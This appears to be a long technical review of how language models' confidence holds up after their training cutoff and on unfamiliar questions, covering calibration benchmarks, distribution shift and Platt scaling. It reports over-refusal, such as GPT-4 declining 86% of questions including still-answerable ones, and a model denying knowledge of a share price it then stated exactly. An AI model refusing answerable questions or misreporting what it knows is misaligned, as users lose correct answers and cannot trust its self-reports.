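Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, built a system that lowers confidence in an answer according to how likely it is to have gone out of date. One model answers the question, and another estimates the probability that the answer is correct. A third takes the answer as a statement and estimates how long it will stay true, assigning probabilities to 13 durations from seconds to centuries. The system adds the probabilities of all durations at least as long as the time since training, then multiplies the original confidence by this sum. For example, if the original confidence is 90%, three years have passed, and the third model gives a 60% chance that the fact lasts at least three years, the new confidence is 54%.

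The test used 322 questions and two systems trained on answers from 2018 but scored against answers from 2021. The answers to 157 of the questions had changed in between. T5 answered from memory, while DPR searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for each way of adjusting confidence.

| Confidence | T5 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.265 | 0.433 |
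| Lowered by the same amount for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Lowered according to the predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Set to zero for every answer that had in fact changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

The method roughly halved the error. Lowering every confidence score by the duration model's average reduction achieved about two thirds of that improvement for T5 and nearly nine tenths for DPR, so most of the benefit came from lowering confidence across the board. Discrimination barely changed, with AUROC going from 0.766 to 0.765 for T5 and from 0.629 to 0.654 for DPR.

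The method also does not account for how long a fact had been true when the training data ended. For example, an officeholder may have been three years into a four-year term at the cutoff, 18 months ago. The system compares those 18 months with the full four years, so it hardly lowers its confidence, even though the term ended six months ago.

T5 and DPR are now outdated, and they got fewer than 40% of the questions right even when graded against the 2018 answers. Zhang and Choi also tried GPT-4 for comparison, and it made the opposite mistake, declining to answer 86% of the questions, including 79% of those whose answers hadn't changed. Declining avoids confident errors, but it also deprives users of answers that were still correct.

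### Daily Oracle and falling accuracy

In a larger test, *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) introduced Daily Oracle, a set of questions that language models wrote from each day's news articles. It has 16,783 true-or-false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions about events between January 2020 and December 2024. Eight models answered without search. Their average accuracy fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end on true-or-false questions, and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple choice, which are relative declines of 21.55% and 11.33%.

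For some models, accuracy fell most steeply after the cutoff. GPT-4, with a cutoff in April 2023, correctly answered 71% of the multiple-choice questions for both 2020 and 2021, but 56% for 2023 and 52% for 2024. Accuracy had also begun to fall before the cutoff. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because training data includes less about recent events, since people go on writing about an event for years.

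Part of the true-or-false decline comes from refusals, which count as wrong. Two Mistral models increasingly replied that they couldn't predict the future, and one ended at 36% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing. From 2020 to 2024, average accuracy fell by 11.9 points across all eight models and by 9.5 points without the two Mistral models.

When Dai and colleagues gave models up to five articles published before the outcome, accuracy generally improved but still declined over the years. Llama-3-8B, however, could do worse with articles from before its cutoff than with none. Even when the prompt contained the article the question came from, accuracy reached about 90% at best, and most models still did worse on questions from later articles. Dai and colleagues attribute the decline to outdated representations inside the models. A change in the questions might also contribute to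 the decline at the very end of the period, since they switched to newer question-writing models in autumn 2024.

Daily Oracle measures only accuracy, so its results don't show whether a model's confidence falls along with its accuracy. Suppose a model's average confidence on true-or-false questions was 70% when its accuracy was 65%, a gap of 5 points. If accuracy then falls to 51%, the gap grows to 19 points if confidence stays at 70%, but remains 5 points if confidence falls to 56%. To measure the gap, a tester has to collect a probability for every answer and plot average confidence beside accuracy for each month before and after the cutoff. The tester also has to count refusals separately, because a model that declines to answer hasn't made a confident error.

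### FinDendro and claims to know

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to confidence. Its benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, month-end share prices and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. A model first tries to pick the right value from three or four candidates. In a separate prompt, each candidate appears twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once as a best guess by someone who doesn't know it.

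Some of these facts are easy to guess, because inflation often stays close to the previous month's figure and the Federal Reserve usually keeps its rate unchanged. The main accuracy score therefore excludes figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value, and gives equal weight to rate rises, cuts and decisions to keep the rate unchanged. That leaves 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing would score about 27%.

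GPT-5 got 76% of the controlled facts right, but some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. If a model either knows a fact or guesses at random, an accuracy of 76% means that it knows about 67%. GPT-5 claimed to know only 38% of all 2,226 facts, and other results in the paper imply that it claimed to know about 45% of the controlled ones. In the next table, the columns for facts known and facts claimed are estimates made in the same way from the published figures for four models.

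| Model | Right | Facts known, allowing for luck | Facts it claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 22% | 52% | 58% | 29% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that most leading models underreport their knowledge. After the corrections, this clearly holds only for GPT-5. DeepSeek and GPT-4o report knowing about as many facts as they get right, and Llama reports knowing more than twice as many as it gets right. DeepSeek's totals match only because its errors cancel out. It gets a third of the facts it reports knowing wrong, and nearly half of those it reports not knowing right.

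GPT-5's caution may not be a calibration error, because "I know this value" doesn't specify a probability. A model that used the phrase only when it was at least 90% sure would still be right about many of the facts it disclaimed. GPT-5's results fit that pattern, since it was right about 95% of the values it claimed to know and 61% of those it didn't. Llama's record is harder to excuse, because it was right about only 58% of the values it claimed to know.

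Llama's accuracy also fell to about the level of guessing for facts dated after the second quarter of 2021, but its answers still claimed knowledge of facts dated until the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later. Its developer, Meta, gives a cutoff of December 2023. If Llama's knowledge of office holders faded on the same schedule, the discount in the example above should start in mid-2021, and its confidence should already be down to 56% on the day of the official cutoff. FinDendro covers only financial facts, so the schedule for politics may be different. GPT-5 did much better. Its accuracy and its claims of knowledge both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff, and it disclaimed knowledge of practically every controlled fact from later dates.

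A model's claims of ignorance become much less informative when the prompt sets a date in the past. Qian and colleagues told each model to assume it was the last day of the month before the fact in question, and to predict the value. GPT-5's claims of already knowing the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. In one case, with the date set to 31 December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing where Intel's shares would close in January, then gave the exact price, $55.51, as its prediction. This is the same leakage problem that affects backtests. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero, also with no loss of accuracy, but DeepSeek's rose from 37% to 46%.

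### Telling an outdated answer from a current one

Low token probabilities might indicate that an answer is outdated. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested this on six open models with between two and nine billion parameters. They asked 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners, and used dates in Wikidata, a public database, to identify which facts had changed since each model's training.

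The usual measures of uncertainty identified the changed facts about as well as chance, with average AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57. A classifier trained on the model's activations, using examples labelled as changed or unchanged, reached between 0.83 and 0.95.

The models tested by Elbadry and colleagues were less certain, on average, when they gave an outdated name than when they gave a correct one, and less certain still when they invented a name. About 31% of outdated answers were more confident than the median correct answer, whereas 50% would be expected if confidence did not differ between the two groups. Elbadry and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that uncertainty does not help detect outdated answers. But the difference is too small for a reliable filter, and 55% of outdated answers passed a screen meant to catch uncertain ones.

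The fitted formula presumably doesn't detect events that happened after the model's training. Elbadry and colleagues found signs that it responds to competition between several people who have held the same post. If so, it measures how changeable a fact is, which the 2023 duration model was meant to estimate from the text. The new formula needs access to the model's activations, so users of closed models can't apply it.

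### What year a model takes it to be

A model can lower its confidence to account for elapsed time only if it has a reasonable estimate of how long ago its training data ended. If it treats its training cutoff as the current date, it has no reason to lower its confidence from 98%.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, looked for this idea of the present in two ways. They asked models for the current year, and they had them continue phrases such as "In 2024 there" to see at which year the verb switched from "was" to "is" or "will". Across 13 models that had been through only the first stage of training, the switch came within 0.85 years of the cutoff on average.

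The models gave a definite answer to a direct question only after the second training stage, which teaches them to follow instructions. Two versions of OLMo 2, an open model with training data up to 2023, then always answered 2023, but the smaller version gave that answer an average probability of only 60% and the larger only 53%.

Telling a model the date can change the year it states without making its verbs consistent with that year. After training with a year in the system prompt, the smaller OLMo 2 repeated the year it was given for 94.6% of 351 target years between 1900 and 2250. The year implied by its verbs matched the target only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. On this second measure, the best of nine Gemma and Qwen models matched the target 53% of the time.

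The test is harsher than ordinary use because most of those target dates were far from the present, while an ordinary user's model has to adjust by only a year or two. The verb a model puts after "In 2024 there" also doesn't measure how sure it is about who is prime minister. Still, a correct reply to "What year is it?" is weak evidence that a model will take the date into account elsewhere.

### Old answers after a reform

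A newer model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it may have learned about a change and still give the old answer. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province certain wards belong to. One old address was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, which is now part of Ho Chi Minh City.

When the question mentioned the reform, at least 20 of the models could name the right new province at least half the time. When it didn't, 14 of these 20 gave only the new province for at most 11% of the wards, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 52%. Other Claude models often named both provinces, usually the old one first.

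Some of these old answers are defensible, because a question that names an abolished district can be read as a question about the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards by their new names, without the old district. With this wording, Opus 5.5 nearly always put the new province first, so its earlier answers had probably followed the wording of the question. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had existed before the reform.

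The models gave no probabilities, so this doesn't measure calibration. But when a model answers with only a name and doesn't mention a reform it has information about, it gives the user no reason to doubt the answer.

### What a date or a search repairs

Stating the date helps most when it is part of the question. When Phan and Nguyen stated today's date in the system prompt, with reasoning switched off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68% to 100% of the wards. Beginning the question with "as of" and the month reduced GPT-6's share of purely old answers by 74 percentage points compared with the system prompt. With reasoning switched on, it eliminated these answers for seven of eight models. Without reasoning, a tool for looking up the date helped little. Five of six models never called it, and when the date was already in the conversation as a tool result, 69% to 99%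 of answers were still old.

These comparisons used 80 addresses, one run each, and a single reform. When the question included the date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 also wrongly assigned some wards unaffected by the reform to a neighbouring province, and their accuracy on unchanged wards fell by about 20 points. A tester who checks only facts that have changed would miss this.

Telling a model the date doesn't inform it of events it has never read about. It can at most lower the model's confidence, and none of these studies measured whether it does so by the right amount. A simple test would be to ask a model repeatedly who holds an office, state a different date each time, and see whether its confidence falls from 98% at the cutoff to about 88% six months later and 70% after eighteen months.

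Search can supply the missing event, but a model that finds both old and current pages may still give an outdated answer. Phan and Nguyen gave seven small models that didn't know about the reform one passage from before it and one from after. Between 14% and 30% of their answers were outdated, and labelling each passage with its date improved the results by at most four percentage points. Five models that already knew about the reform gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time, although they also differed from the first seven in size or developer.

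Newer information doesn't necessarily correct a model's confidence. When Zhang and Choi replaced DPR's 2018 Wikipedia with the 2021 edition, its accuracy rose only from 17.1% to 19.6%, and its ECE fell from 0.433 to 0.370. Discounting its confidence in answers from the old edition had lowered the ECE further, to 0.235. Another experiment combined the two remedies. T5 answered from memory unless the duration model estimated that the fact had probably changed, in which case DPR searched the new edition. This method answered 20.5% of the questions correctly, slightly more than searching every time, and needed a search for fewer than half of them.

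When a model answers from a search result, the elapsed time to use is the age of the page. If a reliable page from two months ago names the holder of the office in the first example, the chance that the person still holds it is 0.8^(1/6), or about 96%. If the page is 18 months old, the chance is about 72%, hardly higher than for the discounted answer from memory.

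## Why calibration fails to carry over to new kinds of question

Calibration can fail because the world changed after the model was trained, as when it still names a governor who has since been defeated. It can also fail when the questions change but the world and the model do not.

Suppose a model gives an 80% probability to events in two subjects, A and B, and that 90% of these events happen in A and 60% in B. If a tester asks 200 such questions about A and 100 about B, 180 + 60 = 240 of the 300 events happen, or 80%, and the model is perfectly calibrated. If the tester instead asks 100 about A and 200 about B, only 90 + 120 = 210 happen, or 70%, and the same forecasts are ten points overconfident. The observed frequency is 0.6 + 0.3w, where w is the share of questions about A, so it equals 0.8 only when w is two thirds.

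A claim that a model is well calibrated therefore means little unless it specifies the questions. The calibration curve for a mixed set can look perfect because underconfidence in one subject cancels overconfidence in another, even though a user who asks only about subject B sees 60% of the events happen. Prophet Arena's low errors were measured mostly on sports, so they are weak evidence of calibration on politics. A model calibrated within each subject would stay calibrated under any mix of those subjects, but few test sets are large enough to check each subject separately.

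### Three kinds of change

The example changes only the mix of questions, a change statisticians call covariate shift. A correction fitted on the original 300 forecasts would leave 80% unchanged, because 80% of them came true, so it would be ten points off after the mix reversed. A correction fitted separately for each subject would raise 80% to 90% in A and lower it to 60% in B. It would work for any mix of A and B, but it would not help with a new subject C.

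The base rate can also change. Suppose a model is calibrated on questions where half the events happen, and it now faces questions where only a fifth do. Suppose too that the evidence is as informative as before, so that events of each outcome look the same in advance as they used to. Then

correct odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

An 80% forecast has odds of 4 to 1. The base rate has fallen from 50% to 20%, which divides the odds by four, so the correct forecast is now 1 to 1, or 50%. The old correction fails here, but a tester can repair it using only the new base rate. For questions that are still open, the new base rate must itself be forecast.

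The most damaging change is in the relation between evidence and outcome. Suppose candidates with a three-point lead in the final polls used to win 80% of the time, but win only 65% of the time once pollsters begin to miss many of one party's voters. Any correction fitted to the old data stops working, and a tester can't detect the change until new outcomes arrive.

All three changes can produce the same miscalibration, such as 80% forecasts that come true 70% of the time. Splitting the forecasts by subject helps to identify which change occurred. If forecasts within each subject come true as often as before, the mix of subjects has changed. If every forecast is off by about the same factor in odds, a changed base rate is the more likely cause. Real question sets often combine the changes, though, and a few dozen forecasts per group are too few to separate them.

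Mathematical guarantees of calibration also depend on new questions being like the earlier ones. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, calibrate a model without knowing any right answers, by asking each question twice and recording whether the two answers agree. They prove that the resulting confidence approaches the true rate of agreement as the number of questions grows, if later questions come from the same distribution. Halving their bound on the error takes more than 64 times as many questions. The bound also covers only agreement, and how closely agreement tracks correctness can vary by subject. A model that has learned an outdated fact, for example, may repeat it every time.

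### From image classifiers to GPT-4

Ovadia and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on copies with blur, noise and other damage of increasing severity. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the damage increased. A calibration correction fitted on clean pictures worked well on other clean pictures but became unreliable on badly damaged ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave better calibration on the damaged pictures.

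*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on calibration in language models, found that large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. On unfamiliar tasks, these predictions still partly separated questions a model could answer from those it couldn't, but they were poorly calibrated.

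The GPT-4 Technical Report (OpenAI, 2023) compares the model's calibration before and after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. On the same subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 when the model had only learned to predict text and 0.074 after post-training. A plausible reason is that text prediction uses the log score, which rewards honest probabilities, whereas a reward for preferred answers doesn't necessarily do so. The test used the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, so it doesn't show how well calibrated GPT-4's written percentages would be.

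Later work by Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) supports the general finding. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* describes overconfidence as the main calibration failure of models trained on human preferences. Other kinds of post-training can also harm calibration, and a 2026 experiment with mathematics shows that much of the harm may occur on subjects the training didn't cover.

### Does calibration training carry over?

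In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each model states its confidence before reasoning and again after answering, and training rewards the accuracy of both figures. They then tested the second figure on new mathematics problems and on three sets not used in training: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (general trivia) and SimpleQA (obscure facts). The table gives the results for the smaller, seven-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the score for stating the same confidence on every question, equal to the model's accuracy on that set.

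| Question set | ECE before training | ECE, trained only to be right | ECE, CALIBER | Accuracy, CALIBER | Brier, CALIBER | Brier, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.028 | 78% | 0.130 | 0.172 |
| GPQA | 0.419 | 0.609 | 0.093 | 38% | 0.246 | 0.236 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.317 | 0.082 | 63% | 0.173 | 0.233 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.789 | 0.296 | 5% | 0.163 | 0.048 |

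Training the model only to answer mathematics problems correctly barely changed its calibration on mathematics but worsened its calibration on the other three sets, most of all on GPQA. Testing on mathematics alone would not have revealed this decline.

Calibration training partly carried over to new kinds of question. CALIBER reduced calibration error on every set, but the remaining error was about three times as large on GPQA and TriviaQA as on mathematics, and ten times as large on SimpleQA. Some of this difference arises because Finlay and colleagues chose the stage of training that did best on the same mathematics problems they report. On SimpleQA, the model's confidence fell, but not nearly as much as its accuracy. The published figures imply that its average confidence was at least 40 points lower than on mathematics, while its accuracy was 73 points lower. On both GPQA and SimpleQA,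 giving every answer the same confidence would have produced a better Brier score.

The larger 30-billion-parameter model transferred better to GPQA (0.025) but not to TriviaQA (0.111) or SimpleQA (0.399). GPQA has only 198 questions, so its figures are the least certain.

The calibration of one comparison method, a simplified version of the earlier method CoCA, depended on the question set. This version asks for confidence only before the model reasons. The larger model trained this way had a low ECE of 0.023 on mathematics, where it was right 83% of the time. On GPQA and TriviaQA, its accuracy was 61% and 62%, and its ECE rose to 0.190 and 0.183. On SimpleQA, its accuracy was 5% and its ECE was 0.756. All four results fit an average confidence of about 80%. The model had apparently learned to give nearly the same confidence to every answer, and that confidence was close to its accuracy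 on mathematics. The mathematics results already showed a sign of this problem, since the AUROC there was 0.508, hardly better than guessing.

A good result on familiar questions also doesn't show which of two methods will transfer to new ones. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets for the two confidence figures, the smaller model did as well as before on mathematics (an error of 0.024 against 0.028), but its error rose from 0.082 to 0.128 on TriviaQA and from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA.

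Jin and colleagues tested a correction on four open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The correction is a single number, called a temperature, which is fitted after training and makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. They fitted it either on multiple-choice questions like those in the test or on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Their own method, CALM, retrains the model to spread its probabilities more widely while still fitting the right answers. The table gives ECEs on multiple-choice questions.

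| Model | No correction | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM trained on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

The temperature fitted on similar questions improved calibration for all four models. The temperature fitted on Alpaca improved it for OLMo but made Llama and Vicuna worse than no correction, and nobody could have known in advance which models it would help.

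CALM had the lowest error of the methods trained on Alpaca for three of the four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the results for Llama and Mistral varied a lot between training runs. When Jin and colleagues trained CALM on multiple-choice questions like those in the test, Mistral's error was 0.253, three times as high as after training on Alpaca. If CALM taught the model to predict which of its answers are right, training on similar questions should have helped. CALM may instead lower confidence in general, by an amount that happened to suit these overconfident models.

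In another test, they trained on one set of factual questions with free-form answers and tested on a second. CALM reduced the average error from 0.085 to 0.067, while every other training method increased it.

### Translation and local knowledge

Some changes to a question leave calibration largely intact. In *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment*, Kale (2026) translated 1,650 questions on trivia, mathematics and logic into Marathi. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave their confidence before and after answering. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose by at most 0.051, and it fell slightly in three of the twelve comparisons.

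Calibration may have changed little under translation because translating a question changes its wording but not the knowledge needed to answer it. The errors were already large in English, however, so the calibration that carried over was often poor. Calibration varied much more by subject than by language. In English, Claude's expected calibration error (ECE) after answering was 0.077 on trivia, 0.108 on mathematics and 0.472 on logic puzzles.

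Kale also had native speakers write 201 questions from Marathi news reports that predated the models' cutoffs. One asks which city the leader of a regional party toured in 2023. When the models gave their confidence before answering, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.421 and Claude 0.378, compared with 0.205 and 0.122 on trivia translated into Marathi. Attempting an answer first reduced the ECE on the news questions to 0.287 for GPT-5.4 and 0.255 for Claude.

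These questions resemble much of what people ask about current events outside the countries that dominate the training data. But they differ from the trivia in other ways, including how graders marked them, and Kale cautions that the poor calibration can't be attributed entirely to local subject matter. A fairer comparison would match local and well-known questions for difficulty and type.

### When only the ranking survives

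A model's estimates of its chances on a new kind of task can be wrong and still roughly rank the cases by difficulty. The clearest example comes from *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, the study of open geometry conjectures mentioned earlier. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated its chance of solving each of the 87 conjectures. The estimates averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solved, but it solved nine (0.103).

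| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model chose the conjectures itself, keeping only those it gave at least a 50% chance. This selection does not explain the result, because events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 60% happen 60% of the time, however many lower-rated ones the forecaster discards. One likely cause is that the mix of problems changed. Most textbook problems have a known solution, but when a conjecture looks manageable and is still open, people who also thought it manageable have often tried and failed to solve it. The researchers found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a full proof.

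The ranking was better, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70. With so few successes, the 95% margin on the AUROC is about ±0.20, which only just excludes 0.5, the value expected from random guessing. The nine successes also aren't fully independent, because one argument settled two of the conjectures and another settled three.

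Replacing each forecast with the success rate of its row would cut the Brier score from 0.351 to 0.083. Giving every conjecture the overall success rate of 10% would cut it to 0.093, so nearly all of the improvement comes from knowing the base rate and little from the model's ranking. Both corrections use success rates known only after the results were in, and another field of mathematics might need a different correction. Still, a mathematician deciding which conjectures to give the model first could have used its forecasts to help order them, even without trusting the stated probabilities.

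A model's confidence can also fail to rank right answers above wrong ones. On the local Marathi questions, the AUROC of confidence before answering was 0.521 for GPT-5.4 and 0.558 for Claude, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

### Long horizons and broken trends

Live tests provide little evidence about forecasts many years ahead, because the outcomes arrive so late. Good Judgment pointed out that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, and that these were disproportionately questions with the shortest horizons.

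Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, avoid the wait for outcomes by using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which rival civilizations grow, trade and fight. A model reads a report on the game after 60 turns and forecasts what will happen over the next 30 to 210 turns. The researchers then continue the game to find out. Averaged over nine models, the Brier score on yes-or-no questions rose from 0.205 at the shortest horizon to 0.287 at 150 turns, then fell to 0.264 at 210. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The models could read the reports, since they made almost no mistakes on questions about the current turn.

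When forecasting quantities, the models gave five values, including one that the outcome should fall below only 10% of the time. For the size of a civilization's treasury, about half the outcomes fell below that value at the two longest horizons, which is a severe calibration failure. But all the questions come from 11 games with computer-controlled players, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

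In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models can do worse on such forecasts. They scored each set of five values with a measure that in effect averages the Brier score over every possible threshold, so a forecast scores worse the further it is from the outcome. In the game, the rank correlation between a model's general capability and its performance was 0.67 at 30 turns and −0.42 at 210. The stronger models detected growth and projected it further, so they missed by more when the growth stopped.

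To isolate the cause, one test used 50 simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed them, and showed the models only the rising phase. The correlation between capability and forecasting performance was −0.62. When growth was linear before a similar fall, it was +0.61. The stronger models were therefore at a disadvantage only when the growth before the reversal was fast, a combination that changes the relation between evidence and outcome.

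The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers had picked those cases because the trends broke. A fairer test used 1,339 American measles seasons, both severe and ordinary, between 1928 and 1962. The correlation fell from 0.64 at two weeks to −0.41 at twenty. The stronger models' high estimates matched the worst peaks better, but ordinary seasons far outnumbered seasons with such peaks.

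Knowing the subject didn't reliably help. Telling the models that the figures were COVID-19 cases, with the country and start date, turned the correlation positive. Similar context changed nothing for hyperinflation, although the models identified the crisis 46 out of 48 times when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that currency reform might stabilize Brazilian prices, but still extrapolated the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

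Yes-or-no questions can hide extreme errors in numerical predictions. If the question is whether cases will exceed 1,000, predictions of ten thousand and ten billion both count as "yes". The stronger models did better on the game's yes-or-no questions (a correlation of 0.45), so a benchmark made only of such questions would have favoured the models with the most extreme errors.

Astral Codex Ten reports the opposite mistake in forecasts of AI progress, which the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, that year. Some experts count these underestimates as one large, correlated miss. Others suspect that past base rates are a poor guide to AI progress. A general rule to distrust growth would improve forecasts of epidemics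 but make forecasts of AI progress worse.

### Rare events

A model calibrated on ordinary forecasting questions may be badly wrong about rare events, even if its evidence is equally good. Suppose 30% of the events in its training set happened, and it now gives a 10% probability to an event of a kind that happens 1% of the time. By the odds formula above, the right probability is about 0.3%.

Checking small probabilities takes many questions. If a model gives 1% to each of 100 independent events and three happen, that is only weak evidence of miscalibration, because a calibrated forecaster would see three or more about 8% of the time. A tester needs about 300 such forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting that the true rate is 3%, and about 3,000 to detect the same threefold error at 0.1%. Coups and financial crises are too rare to provide samples this large quickly. A tester can simulate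 any number of them, but simulations can't show how often real ones happen.

### Conditional questions

Governments often want to know what would follow from a decision. A conditional question is about how likely an outcome is if another event happens, such as a recession in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 midterms. The causal question is whether the win would itself change the chance of a recession. The answers can differ, because a weak economy might both help the Democrats win and lead to a recession. A forecaster can therefore be right to give a high conditional probability without believing that the election result affects the economy.

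After talking to people at the Forecasting Research Institute, Astral Codex Ten reported that the institute had tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier, and that they did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The models seemed partly to misunderstand what a conditional question was. Searches up to early December 2026 did not find the institute's own report of this test, so its size, the models and the scores are unknown. The account also doesn't specify whether the problem was calibration or discrimination. The people interviewed at the institute expected gradual improvement, thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters, and planned a new benchmark within months.

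In a small test, Lee and colleagues copied a saved game, switched one civilization's government to a republic or gave the civilization 500 gold, and played on. All nine models forecast the altered games better when the prompt mentioned the change. But Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 for the original games to 0.360 for the change to a republic. Its score was 0.165 when the prompt used conditional wording with no real change to the game, so the wording alone did not cause the worse score. The researchers describe these results as a demonstration, too small to measure the effect properly.

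Models also struggle to keep related forecasts consistent, which conditional questions require. Andrews and Sarkar found that forecasts of share returns contradicted one another more when the events had more logical links, and that irrelevant details could increase contradictions tenfold. Spotting a contradiction doesn't reveal which forecast to change. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong.

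Real conditional questions are also hard to score, because the condition has to come true first. If each condition has a 20% chance, a tester needs 1,500 questions to get about 300 that can be scored. Causal questions are harder still, because nobody can observe what the other decision would have led to. I found no calibration curve for a recent model on real conditional questions or on forecasts several years ahead.

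## Correcting and training a model's probabilities

If events that a model gives a 90% chance have happened only 70% of the time, recalibration replaces its 90% with 70%. This works even on a model available only through a chat window. Developers can also train the model itself, with rewards that depend on how events turned out. Both methods rely on past questions, so they can fail on new kinds of question.

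### Platt scaling

The most common recalibration formula is Platt scaling, also called logistic recalibration:

new p = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds, and σ converts log odds back into a probability. The same formula in odds is

new odds = e^b × (old odds)^a.

An overconfident model needs a value of a below 1. A 90% forecast has odds of 9 to 1. With a = 0.6 and b = 0, the odds become 9^0.6, or about 3.7 to 1, which is 79%. A model whose probabilities are too close to 50% needs a value of a above 1. With a = 1.73 and b = 0, 90% becomes 98% and 60% becomes 67%.

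The number b shifts all the forecasts in one direction, which corrects a model that leans towards "yes" or "no". For example, setting a = 1 and b = ln(1/4) lowers a forecast of 80% to 50%, the same base-rate correction as in the previous section. If a is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change.

A tester fits the formula by finding the a and b that give the best log score for forecasts on settled questions. For the 100 invented forecasts in the section on scoring, these are a = 0.53 and b = −0.30, which turn 10% into 19%, 30% into 32%, 60% into 48% and 90% into 70%. The Brier score improves from 0.224 to 0.208, the same as if every forecast were replaced with its group's observed frequency. But 100 forecasts are too few to estimate a precisely. The 95% interval for a runs from about 0.25 to 0.8, so the right replacement for 90% could be anything from 54% to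 83%.

Metaculus has tested Platt scaling on the bots in its tournaments. The method improved their forecasts from the first two quarters of 2025 by an average of 0.016 in Brier score on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. Both gains are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.00005). A forecaster would gain 0.016 by removing an error of about 13 percentage points from every forecast.

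### What a wrong correction costs

Suppose a model hedged on a set of questions, so that 92% of the events it put at 80% happened. A tester fits a = 1.73 on these questions, and the correction turns 80% into 92%. The table shows the expected Brier score for the 80% forecasts on these questions and on two other sets, one where the model is calibrated and one where it is overconfident.

| Share of the events that happen | Left at 80% | a = 1.73 (gives 92%) | a = 0.6 (gives 70%) |
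|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 0.088 | 0.074 | 0.123 |
| 80% | 0.160 | 0.174 | 0.171 |
| 65% | 0.250 | 0.299 | 0.230 |

Pushing the probabilities toward 0 and 1 improves the score by 0.014 on the original questions, worsens it by the same amount where the model was already calibrated, and worsens it by 0.049 where the model was overconfident. Pulling them toward 0.5 with a = 0.6 improves the score on the overconfident forecasts but worsens it on the other two sets.

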